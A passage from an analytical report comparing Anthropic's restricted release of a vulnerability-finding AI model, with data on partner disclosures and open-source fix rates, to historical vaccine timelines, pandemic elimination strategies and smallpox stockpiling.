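Later changes widened access without making the strongest models public. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and the addition of Mythos 5 to Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that Claude Security customers receive the model's findings but cannot use the model directly.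 On 6 October, Anthropic opened a program through which security teams can apply for three levels of access, and moved Glasswing members into one of those levels.

### What the selected companies did

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares, from October 2025 to September 2026, the twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with 267 Chinese firms. None of the Chinese firms could join because Anthropic had barred Chinese-controlled companies from all its models in September 2025.

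Mosk estimated the equation log(1 + N) = α + δ + βG. N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a given month, α is the firm's usual level, and δ is the change common to all firms that month. G is 1 once a firm has access and 0 otherwise, so β measures the difference that came with access. The estimate of β was 0.784, which means the firms with access disclosed about 2.2 times (e^0.784) as many flaws as they would have had they followed the Chinese firms' trend. Each had disclosed about 29 a month before the launch, and the estimate implies about 36 more a month.

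| Type of flaw | Monthly average per firm before launch | Multiplied by about |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29 | 2.2 |
| High-impact | 14 | 2.5 |
| Usable over a network without a login | 5 | 2.1 |
| Memory errors | 8 | 1.9 |
| Flaws that no automatic test can confirm | 16 | 2.1 |

Memory errors often crash a program, so an AI system can easily check whether a flaw it suspects is real. The increase in the last row suggests that AI also helped find flaws that a tester can recognize only by understanding what the software should do.

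The firms do not seem to have simply published a backlog of known flaws. Publishing a backlog would have lengthened the median time between reserving a public identifier for a flaw and disclosing it, but that time fell from 75 days to 22. Flaws credited to the firms' own staff also rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month.

Those internal finds account for only a third to two fifths of the increase. Reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024. Independent researchers had no access to Mythos Preview, so part of the increase probably came from other AI tools.

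#### How much was due to Mythos Preview?

The comparison with Chinese firms has weaknesses. Anthropic chose its partners, and they are much larger than most of the Chinese firms. Chinese law also requires software makers to report flaws to a ministry within two days and limits what anyone can share abroad. But those rules date from 2021, and Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch. The study also found no effect when it set the launch date a year earlier, which makes a long-standing difference in trends less likely.

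A harder problem is that the factor of 2.2 may partly reflect access to American AI in general. Chinese firms could not use OpenAI's models either, while the partners could use GPT-5.5 from late April as well as Anthropic's newer public models.

Mosk also compared the partners with 26 large firms outside China that were not Glasswing members at launch. Relative to this group, the partners' disclosures rose by only about 40%, and this estimate is less certain. The comparison stops in May because some of these firms may have joined in June. The shorter period explains part of the difference from the comparison with Chinese firms, where the increase was also smaller in the first two months than later. The 40% figure is closer to the effect of Mythos Preview alone, but it covers too short a period to show the full effect.

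Lbath and colleagues found a wider increase. Between January and October 2026, software makers and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own products as in the same months of 2025, while third parties such as researchers and bug bounty programs published 1.6 times as many. Oracle, which was not a named partner, was among the six organizations responsible for most of the growth. This suggests that owning the code helped many organizations, whether or not they were in Glasswing.

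#### Could the companies keep up with the fixes?

Mosk found that the partners' time to fix flaws reported by the Zero Day Initiative did not rise relative to that of other software makers. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions also passed on fixes as quickly as before, in a median of one day.

These results cover only flaws that firms fixed and disclosed. On 22 May, Anthropic announced in its first progress report, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The 13 firms' extra disclosures come to about 470 a month, or roughly 2,800 in six months. The two counts cover different organizations, and flaws in a company's internal systems often have no public record. But the difference is large enough that many flaws may still have been unfixed.

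The study also did not track whether users installed the patches. It measures L, the preparation period in the exposure model, but not the adoption half-life.

#### Did attacks fall?

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the flaws in the partners' software within a month of disclosure. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the share for Chinese firms. Most of the decline was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure.

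However, the partners disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited can fall by half even if no attacks are prevented. Thirteen firms disclosing 29 flaws each publish 377 a month, and 6.5 is 1.7% of that. If each firm discloses 36 more, the total is 845, and 6.5 is 0.8% of that.

Mosk calls the fall in the share suggestive, partly because there were only 13 treated firms. In addition, only eight flaws in the Chinese comparison group were exploited within three months, compared with 59 at the partners. The estimates of the number of attacks rule out a doubling but not a moderate change in either direction.

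Attackers don't seem to have exploited the additional flaws, although they can learn from each disclosure where to look. Public exploit code for the partners' flaws rose by about two thirds, roughly in line with disclosures. If attackers start using more of that code, users who haven't installed the patches will be at greater risk than if the flaws had stayed secret.

#### Where outside researchers went

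Mosk followed 7,237 independent researchers who earn money by finding flaws in large companies' products. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the partners' code in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in that code than one who had not worked on the partners' code, and about two and a half times as many in code from other firms outside China. Researchers did not become less active overall.

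Some of the benefit may have spread this way to companies without access. Among researchers who had mostly worked on the partners' code, the effect was small, at about one fewer flaw per person in that code every two years. Part of the decline may have begun before the launch.

### Open-source maintainers

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real and 62.4% to be as serious as the model had rated them.

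The reports were harder to act on. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic said such a flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average could reflect only the quickest fixes, since most of the flaws were still open.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier complained that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. He also rejected the claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. The independent tests that Mosk cites put Mythos ahead at a different skill, building exploits, though GPT-5.5 was not far behind. On one set of 898 known flaws, Mythos produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120.

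Anthropic addresses the problem of trust with a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. The hash does not reveal the report, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. When the secrecy period ends, Anthropic publishes the report, and anyone can check it against the hash. A match shows that the report already existed when Anthropic posted the hash. Outsiders still cannot judge findings whose reports remain secret.

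#### 217 fixes in 37,966 findings

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities, assessed the ledger harshly. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings on 2 November. The ledger marked 217 of them as fixed, which would be a fix rate of 0.6%. In the eight weeks before, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

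A fix rate should be calculated from the number of reports maintainers received, not from all 37,966 findings, because maintainers can only fix flaws they know about. The findings are candidates, which Anthropic (2026) defines in its glossary as all the distinct crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. Some are false, some repeat other findings, and maintainers have never heard of most of them. The total mainly measures how quickly the model produces leads.

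Lbath and colleagues measure fixes as a share of the reports sent to maintainers. By November, Anthropic's program had sent 5,087 reports, and maintainers had fixed 629 (12%). Security firms had reviewed 1,871 of the reports, and maintainers had fixed 464 of those (25%). Anthropic had sent the other 3,216 directly, without such a review, and maintainers had fixed 165 (5%).

The 629 fixes are almost three times VulnCheck's 217, probably because the two figures come from different parts of Anthropic's site. The dashboard counts every patch that appeared after a report, while the ledger reveals a finding's details only when its secrecy period ends. VulnCheck's own search found 442 CVE records that it could attribute to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

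VulnCheck is right that unfixed flaws are piling up. A message on Openwall's mailing list (2026) quoted the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which showed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. Between then and November, Anthropic sent about 650 reports a month and maintainers fixed about 100. At that rate of fixing, the remaining 4,458 flaws would take nearly four years, although some may not need a fix.

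VulnCheck also argues that the flaws were less dangerous than Anthropic claimed, because attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic was looking for flaws that attackers had not yet found. If the program works, few of those flaws should appear in records of attacks.

#### Fix rates by reporting route

Lbath and colleagues compared how several programs for finding software flaws contact the people who own the code. The programs included OSS-Fuzz and syzbot, which are automated testing systems that predate language models, and Big Sleep, Google's AI agent for finding flaws.

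| Program | How the reports arrive | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days (2021) | Built into the project's own workflow | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Google Project Zero (2019–21) | Selected reports to outsiders | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep (to October 2026) | Selected reports to outsiders | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain (to February 2026) | Selected reports to outsiders | 62 | 36 | 58% |
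| syzbot, within 90 days (2019–23) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet (to November 2026) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm (to November 2026) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly (to November 2026) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
| XBOW on the bug bounty site HackerOne (to June 2025) | Bulk reports to outsiders | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

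The syzbot row shows that bulk reports had low fix rates before AI began finding flaws. But the programs differ in their targets and the severity of their findings, so the reporting route may not explain the whole difference in fix rates.

The comparison is also unfair because the OSS-Fuzz and syzbot figures count fixes made within 90 days of each report, while Anthropic's totals include reports that maintainers had only just received. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its 3,216 direct reports by 22 May, so about two thirds went out later. A fairer figure would be the number of reports from a single month that maintainers had fixed within 90 days.

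### Why partners and maintainers fared so differently

A company that scans its own code can pass each finding to the programmers responsible, test the fix in private and decide when to release it. In its progress report, Anthropic says business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model weaker than Mythos Preview, to patch more than 2,100 flaws through Claude Security in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed largely to the customers fixing their own code. Its figures do not show how serious the flaws were.

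Paid staff help projects fix vulnerabilities even when the code is public. Mozilla pays developers to maintain its open-source Firefox browser. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. A volunteer who maintains a small library in the evenings cannot increase their output that much, even with good vulnerability reports.

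Somebody also has to check whether each finding is real, important and new. At the partners, paid security teams did this. For open-source projects, Anthropic hired outside firms, but they could not check findings as fast as the model produced them. In October it launched OSS Scanner, a service that projects can sign up for. VulnCheck says this moves the checking to maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports they received. They decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and accepted six, all of low severity.

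Those rejections are consistent with the 94% accuracy now listed in Anthropic's ledger for findings reviewed by security firms. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed if the firm judges it real, even if it duplicates another or the maintainer decides not to fix it. Maintainers care whether a bug endangers users, and many bugs do not.

Duplicate findings added to maintainers' load. Between September and November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that repeats another of its own, and it admitted that many of these had already gone out to maintainers, who may have had to examine the same bug twice. VulnCheck took the increase as evidence that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited, but Anthropic labels rediscoveries of known issues differently.

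Waiting does cause some overlap with other finders. In September, VulnCheck identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

### Restricted releases by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI let anyone use GPT-5.5 but limited high-risk security work in the public version, and it offered a less restricted version to professionals it had vetted. *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (Axios, 2026) describes this as a two-tier system and reports that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

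OpenAI's approach can reach more defenders, but attackers can use the same model if they get around its safeguards or the identity checks. Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether such checks reduce misuse. They also report that partners had to reverse only 0.53% of the fixes that Defense Factory, an OpenAI system, wrote for them.

Google ran its agents itself and sent the results to maintainers. Its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025, and maintainers had fixed 82 of the 87 flaws that Big Sleep had reported by October 2026. Anthropic's program reported flaws in bulk and led to more fixes, 629, despite a much lower fix rate. It also left maintainers with thousands of open reports, which could delay their response to the next serious report.

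### What did the delay buy, and for whom?

Z.ai planned to make GLM-5.3 available for download about 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The launch partners had more than five months before that date because they started in March. The organizations that joined on 2 June had less than three months, and had to pass Anthropic's security checks first. Independent researchers and companies in China and Russia never got access to Mythos Preview.

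The number of organizations understates how many people benefited, since a fix in Windows or Chrome protects everyone who installs it. But how many people were protected in time depends heavily on when the partner released the fix. If it released one on 15 June, 74 days before GLM-5.3 was due to become available, about 85% of users would have had the fix by the due date, assuming the 27-day half-life of silent updates. Coverage would have been 61% at the rate of organizations, which take roughly 55 days to patch half of the flaws known to be under attack. For a fix released on 15 August, the figures fall to 28% and 15%.

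The delay was too short for most open-source projects to complete even the preparation stage. More than two months after the delay ended, they had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws, and Anthropic had not yet told them about most of its findings. More time would have helped them only if they also had more people to check reports and write patches. Owners of routers from the Chinese makers Tenda and TOTOLINK depended on the manufacturers' weaker tools and on whatever outside researchers found.

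Attackers could still get AI help with hacking despite the restriction. Aikido Attack, an AI agent that finds security flaws, was open to any paying customer. Lbath and colleagues report that a security company checked its findings around May and judged 96% of them genuine. Attackers who could pay for such a service may already have been able to find flaws in ordinary software. But they lacked a model that could do the same in code that experts had examined for years, and build exploits as well as Mythos Preview could.

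Attack records cannot yet show how much the partners' fixes helped. Mosk's one-month results cover flaws disclosed up to August, so attackers could not have used GLM-5.3 during most of that period. The partners' products also have only about four zero-days a month. A drop of a quarter would mean 18 in six months instead of 24, which could easily be chance. A quicker test would be to run GLM-5.3 on the March and August versions of the same programs and count the exploitable flaws it finds in each. If the partners used their time well, it should find fewer in the August versions.

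## How long do vaccines and drugs take?

A new vaccine has usually taken ten years or more to develop. The first COVID-19 vaccines took eleven months, but another year passed before half the world's population had received a full course. Drugs have been quicker only when doctors could use an existing one.

### From genome to protection

Developers start from the pathogen's genome, its full genetic sequence, and choose a part of the pathogen that the immune system can learn to recognize. They test a candidate vaccine in animals and then in small groups of people (phases 1 and 2) to check its safety and find the right dose. In phase 3, thousands of volunteers receive the vaccine or a placebo, and researchers count how many in each group fall ill. A regulator must then authorize the vaccine, factories must make it, health services must deliver it, and people must accept it.

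Before 2020, the mumps vaccine was the fastest ever developed, at about four years. Its developer collected a sample of the virus in 1963, and the vaccine reached the American market at the end of 1967. Ervebo, a vaccine against the Zaire type of Ebola, was more typical. It had protected monkeys in tests by 2005, but human trials began only in 2014, during an epidemic in West Africa, and regulators approved it in 2019. Much of that time was spent waiting for money and for an outbreak in which to test it.

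The table compares rough historical durations with those for COVID-19, counted from 11 January 2020, when the virus's genome became public. For each stage, it uses the fastest vaccine that went through a full phase 3 trial.

| Stage | Usual time | COVID-19 | Can it overlap with other stages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and animal tests | 2–5 years | 65 days to the first human dose | Partly: some animal tests can run alongside phase 1 |
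| Phases 1 and 2 | 2–4 years | 133 days | Partly: developers can merge the two |
| Phase 3 | 2–4 years | 105 days to the first result | Not with phase 1, which has to settle the dose |
| Authorization | About 1 year | 23 days | Yes: regulators can review data as they arrive |
| Manufacturing | Up to several years for a new factory | Began during the trials | Yes, if somebody accepts the financial risk |

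Design was the quickest part. Moderna settled on its vaccine's sequence within two days of the genome's publication and gave the first trial dose on 16 March. Phase 3 trials began on 27 July, Pfizer and BioNTech announced the first result on 9 November, and Britain authorized their vaccine on 2 December. The first person outside a trial received it on 8 December, day 332. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) uses that date as the start of the global campaign and estimates that vaccination prevented 14.4 million deaths in its first year, based only on officially reported COVID-19 deaths.

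Government funding made most of the overlap between testing and manufacturing possible. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew which vaccines worked, and some of those orders were never filled. Australia agreed to buy 51 million doses of a vaccine from the University of Queensland, then cancelled the order in December 2020 because the vaccine caused false positives in HIV tests.

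Phase 3 is harder to speed up, because the trial has to wait until enough volunteers catch the disease. Pfizer and BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people and gave half of them the vaccine. In the final analysis, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group had fallen ill, so the vaccine's efficacy was 1 − 8/162, or 95%. If the disease had been a tenth as common, a trial of that size would have needed roughly ten times as long to collect the same number of cases. The Zika epidemic faded before researchers could finish testing a vaccine, leaving them with too few cases.

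The same limit applies to an engineered pathogen that nobody has released. Defenders can use a delay to design a vaccine, test its safety and make doses, but they cannot directly measure whether it protects people. Regulators would have to rely on animal experiments, or on immune responses that predict protection. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) recommends that regulators set up procedures for both.

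### The wait for coverage

The United States had fully vaccinated half of its population by 6 August 2021, 573 days after the genome's publication. About 42% of that time came after the first person received an authorized vaccine. The world reached half around January 2022. Low-income countries as a group had not done so by late 2023, when only about a third of their people had received at least one dose.

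Rich countries bought most of the early supply of COVID-19 vaccines, and many poor countries lacked cold storage and staff. The World Health Organization set a target of 40% coverage in every country by the end of 2021. More than 90 countries missed it, according to *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19* (Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues, 2024). More than 40 missed even the 20% target set by COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines.

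Late starts led to more deaths in middle-income countries too. *Estimating the impact of implementation and timing of the COVID-19 vaccination programme*, a study of Brazilians over 60, estimates that vaccination saved about 58,000 lives in its first seven months and could have saved another 47,000 if the government had started earlier.

### Seventeen years of preparation

The 332 days don't include the earlier research that made that speed possible. SARS, a related coronavirus, spread in 2003, and MERS followed in 2012. By studying these viruses, researchers learned that a vaccine should target the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. In 2017 they described a change to the MERS spike that holds it in the shape that produces the best antibodies, and both Moderna and Pfizer used the same change in their COVID-19 vaccines.

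Both vaccines use mRNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The recipient's cells make the spike, so a developer can target a new virus by changing the instructions while keeping most of the manufacturing process. But early mRNA caused inflammation and broke down quickly in the body. In 2005, researchers reported a chemical change that reduced the inflammation. Others developed fatty particles to protect the molecule, and Moderna had been testing mRNA vaccines in people since 2015.

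If SARS was the first credible sign of a dangerous coronavirus, the preparation period was almost 18 years. Even that much time doesn't guarantee a vaccine. Scientists published the genome of HIV in 1985 and still have no vaccine against it, because the virus mutates quickly and persists in immune cells. The COVID-19 record shows how fast developers can work when they already know what to target, but it is a poor guide to a pathogen designed to evade immunity.

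### Drugs

Existing drugs were the first to help against COVID-19. On day 111, the United States authorized emergency use of remdesivir, an antiviral its maker had earlier tested against Ebola. On day 157, a British trial reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Doctors could use it at once because they knew its side effects and hospitals already stocked it.

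New drugs took longer. The first antibody treatment received emergency authorization in the United States on day 303, but most such antibodies lost effectiveness against later variants. Paxlovid, an antiviral pill, followed on day 711, although Pfizer had based it partly on a compound from its 2002–03 SARS research.

A drug has an advantage over a vaccine because it only has to reach people who fall ill, rather than everyone in advance. But it has to reach them quickly, since patients need to start Paxlovid within about five days of their first symptoms, so its coverage depends on testing.

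Fewer drugs than vaccines are being prepared for the next pandemic. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reports that funding for treatments has fallen more steeply than funding for vaccines or diagnostic tests. Candidate drugs remain stuck in early development, and the US National Institutes of Health has closed its centers for discovering antiviral drugs. A new international coalition for developing treatments was due to start in 2026 with limited money, focusing on two families of viruses.

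### The H1N1 vaccine of 2009

The swine flu vaccine took half as long to arrive as the COVID-19 vaccines but did far less good. The United States declared an emergency over the new H1N1 influenza virus on 26 April 2009 and began vaccinating in early October, about 160 days later. Regulators could approve the vaccine in mid-September without a large efficacy trial because manufacturers update flu vaccines for new strains every year.

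Slow production limited the US vaccination program against the 2009 H1N1 flu, because most manufacturers grew the virus in chicken eggs and it grew poorly. *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010* (Borse, Shrestha and colleagues, 2013) reports that the first supplies were only 25–50% of what officials had projected. By the end of May 2010, about 81 million people, or 27% of the population, had received the vaccine.

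Meanwhile, the autumn wave had passed. Borse and colleagues estimate that the vaccine prevented about 1 million cases and 300 deaths, in a pandemic that caused about 61 million cases and 12,500 deaths in the country. They then modeled earlier start dates, keeping the number of doses in each week of the program the same.

| Start of the program | Cases prevented | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Actual start | 1.03 million | |
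| 1 week earlier | 1.30 million | +27% |
| 2 weeks earlier | 1.63 million | +59% |
| 8 weeks earlier | 4.18 million | +306% |

No other program-wide change tested prevented as many additional cases as the earlier start. Changing which groups were vaccinated first raised the number of prevented cases by 2–14%, less than starting one week earlier would have. A vaccine that was 85% effective in most groups, instead of 62%, would have raised it by 38%, about as much as starting nine or ten days earlier.

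Even with an eight-week head start, the vaccine would have prevented only about 7% of cases. This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out the people whom vaccine recipients would otherwise have infected. *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics*, which simulates transmission, finds that extra doses in October would have made little difference, but that the same doses two months earlier would have cut infections significantly.

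An epidemic does its harm in waves, unlike the steady attacks in the exposure model, so getting a vaccine a week sooner prevents far more harm just before a peak than after it. COVID-19 vaccines took twice as long as the H1N1 vaccine, but there was more harm left to prevent when they arrived, partly because restrictions had slowed the virus and partly because it was much deadlier than H1N1.

### The 100 Days Mission

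In 2021 the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine-development organization funded by governments and charities, proposed cutting the time it takes to develop a new vaccine to 100 days. The G7 and G20 supported the goal, which also covers treatments and diagnostic tests. CEPI wants much of the work done before an outbreak. Researchers would build a library of prototype vaccines for the most dangerous virus families, countries would approve trial plans, and factories would stay ready to switch products.

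Barnsley and colleagues estimated what this could have achieved against COVID-19. They fitted a transmission model to excess mortality (deaths above the number expected from earlier years) in 180 countries and territories, excluding China. They then simulated starting every country's vaccination campaign 232 days earlier, with the first vaccinations on 20 April 2020, and running it at the same pace. The table shows how many deaths this would have prevented by the end of 2021, depending on what governments did with their restrictions.

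| Restrictions | Earlier vaccine alone | With more manufacturing and stronger health systems |
|---|---|---|
| As they were | 8.33 million | 11.01 million |
| Lifted gradually after vaccinating older people, schools first | 7.12 million | 10.30 million |
| Lifted within two months of reaching a coverage target | 5.76 million | 9.20 million |

The 8.33 million deaths amount to 57% of the excess mortality in that period. Lower-middle-income countries account for 4.80 million of them, because many had vaccinated few people when the Delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries account for 1.33 million. In the last row, governments accept saving fewer lives in exchange for fewer restrictions. With the earlier vaccine alone, the average country would have had about 70 fewer days of restrictions.

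Several assumptions make these figures optimistic. By keeping the historical pace, the model assumes that factories could have produced as many doses in spring 2020 as they did the following winter. It also starts the 100 days when the genome became public. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks the mission, starts them when the WHO declares an international emergency, and aims to have products ready for large-scale production by day 100. The WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency on 30 January 2020, so a mission that met its target exactly would have finished on 9 May, with large-scale production still to come.

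Testing is the hardest part to fit in. The COVID-19 phase 3 trials took 105 days to produce a first result, which is longer than the mission allows for the entire process. Meeting the target would probably mean vaccinating people based on immune responses and experience with similar vaccines, while the efficacy trial continues.

Barnsley and colleagues also warn that people might have taken fewer precautions if they expected a vaccine soon, and that earlier vaccination could have sped up or slowed the evolution of new variants. CEPI paid for the study, though the researchers say they controlled its design.

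#### Funding in 2026

In January 2026, the secretariat judged that the 100-day target was "not yet achievable in many areas" and named American funding cuts as a major reason. In 2025 the US government canceled more than $700 million in funding for Moderna's mRNA bird flu vaccine for humans. CEPI replaced $54.3 million of it, according to TimesLIVE's *Vaccines are a national security issue, says global health official* (2026). The US health department also wound down 22 other mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million, and the government closed Project NextGen, a program for better coronavirus vaccines.

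These cuts matter beyond the United States, which accounts for 72% of the mRNA candidates in clinical development. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA. Other countries are building capacity, and a WHO program has passed mRNA technology to 11 manufacturers in poorer countries, but the secretariat doesn't expect the new centers to offset the wider decline in funding soon.

CEPI is asking for $2.5 billion in new money for 2027–2031. Part of it would secure regional manufacturing capacity for 1–2 billion doses, according to the allAfrica article *Nigeria*. By September, Norway and Britain had together pledged up to $240 million, just under a tenth of the request (CEPI, 2026). The secretariat's mandate ends in March 2027.

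#### A test in the Congo

On 15 May 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the Zaire type of Ebola. No approved vaccine existed. The University of Oxford took a candidate from concept to clinical trial in eight weeks and announced its first human dose on 24 July, 70 days after the declaration, according to Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026). By then the Serum Institute of India had made about 620,000 doses in two weeks, according to Nation Thailand's *Oxford vaccinates first volunteer in Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine trial* (2026).

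Day 100 was 23 August. CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026), published four days later, announced funding for a fifth candidate, which had not yet reached human trials. The Oxford vaccine entered an efficacy trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on 30 November, day 199, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

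| | COVID-19 | Bundibugyo |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Genome published | Outbreak declared |
| First human dose | Day 65 | Day 70 |
| Efficacy trial begins | Day 198 | Day 199 |

Five years after CEPI proposed the mission, developers were reaching these two milestones no faster than before. The comparison is a little unfair to the Bundibugyo effort, which had far less money and had to set up its trial during an Ebola outbreak. But scientists had known about the virus since 2007, and the developers were adapting a technology Oxford had already used against COVID-19.

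Manufacturing was not the obstacle this time, since most of the doses sat in reserve for four months while researchers checked the vaccine's safety and prepared the trial. Over that period, confirmed cases rose from about 2,900 in late July to more than 7,200 by 13 September (CEPI, *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling*, 2026) and over 12,100 by the end of November. Using the doses sooner might have saved lives if the vaccine works. If it doesn't, people who thought they were protected might have taken more risks, and a harmful vaccine could have damaged trust in the next one.

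Ervebo, already licensed against the Zaire type, entered the same trial only in October. Doctors had used it for years, so the delay probably had more to do with the difficulty of organizing a trial during an outbreak than with laboratory work. The secretariat had warned in January that many trial networks lacked steady funding, staff and computer systems between epidemics.

### New Zealand and Australia

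The experience of New Zealand and Australia is close to a real test of delaying a threat until a defense is ready. Both closed their borders to most travelers in March 2020 and used quarantine, testing and lockdowns to end local outbreaks. They kept infections rare for most of the time until most people were vaccinated. Each had fully vaccinated half its population by October 2021. New Zealand found the Omicron variant spreading locally in January 2022, about 740 days after the virus's genome was published, and by then about three quarters of its people had received two doses.

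*Lessons learned and lessons missed* compared mortality in 40 industrialized countries and US states over 52 weeks before mass vaccination. It found that mortality was 3–6% below the expected level in Australia, New Zealand and Iceland, and at least 20% above it in the United States. Mortality could fall below the expected level because the restrictions also stopped influenza.

*The great divide* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) compared 193 countries in 2020 and 2021. Those that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had excess mortality of −2.1 per 100,000 people, against 166.5 in the other countries.

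A delay can also just postpone deaths, and these studies would miss those deaths because they end before the two countries reopened. Most later estimates put New Zealand's total excess mortality close to zero even at the end of 2023, after most of its people had caught the virus. Hong Kong, like mainland China, did not use much of the time its delay provided. When infections surged there in early 2022, most residents over 80 had not been fully vaccinated, and about 9,000 people (about 120 per 100,000) died within a few months.

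#### What it cost

Australia spent about A$89 billion on its main wage subsidy, and New Zealand spent more than NZ$18 billion on its own. Melbourne was in lockdown for a total of 262 days. Many citizens abroad could not get home because quarantine places were scarce. In 2022, New Zealand's High Court ruled that the way the government had allocated these places unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to return.

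The economic costs of keeping the virus out should be compared with those in countries that let it spread, which also paid for subsidies and lockdowns. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent economic harm from keeping the virus out. In *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes*, Summers, Kerr and colleagues (2025) report that Australia, New Zealand and Ireland did best on growth and unemployment among high-income island countries. On the median day, Australia's restrictions were the strictest of the group and New Zealand's were the least strict, because early lockdowns let life inside New Zealand's border return to normal.

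Growth figures have problems too. PHCC, a New Zealand center for public health communication, points out that Ireland ranked well partly because technology and drug companies with headquarters there did well during the pandemic. GDP also doesn't measure the loss from a missed funeral or a year apart from one's children.

#### Are islands special?

Islands can close a few airports and ports, while most countries have land borders that workers and lorries cross every day. Australia and New Zealand are also rich and far from their neighbors, and they had several weeks to watch the virus spread elsewhere. Governments with these advantages were more likely to try elimination, so differences in results between strategies are partly due to geography.

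The evidence supports much of this objection. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates* finds negative excess mortality for 2020 and 2021 combined in only seven countries and territories. Taiwan, Japan, New Zealand, Iceland, Antigua and Barbuda, and Barbados are islands. Mongolia, the seventh, has long land borders with Russia and China.

Being an island did not guarantee low mortality, however. Mortality in England and Wales rose by 15–20% in the 52 weeks that *Lessons learned and lessons missed* examined, while Norway, which has a long land border with Sweden, had no detectable change. Geography seems to have made a long delay easier to achieve and more reliable, while government decisions determined whether a country had one at all.

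New Zealand and Australia also depended on other countries to finish testing the vaccines, because they had too few infections to run their own phase 3 trials. If every country had kept the virus out equally well, the trials would have taken much longer, and countries would have had to keep the virus out for much longer while they waited.

### Stockpiles

Governments can avoid most of the preparation period by making a defense before the threat appears. The United States did this for smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980 but which a state or terrorist group might still release. In 2001 it had about 15 million doses of old vaccine. After the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, it added to an earlier order by buying 155 million new doses for $428 million. A drug company found more than 80 million forgotten doses in storage, and a trial showed that old vaccine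 still worked when diluted to a fifth of its strength. By 2003 the country had enough for every resident.

This was possible because the hard stages were already done, so only distribution and uptake would remain in an attack. Doctors had used smallpox vaccine for almost two centuries, the virus changes slowly, and vaccination can protect people even a few days after exposure.

In December 2002, the US government announced a plan to vaccinate about half a million health workers against smallpox before any outbreak, so that they could respond safely to one. Fewer than 40,000 accepted. Workers declined because they saw no sign of an attack, the vaccine occasionally caused heart inflammation, and compensation for injuries was initially unclear.

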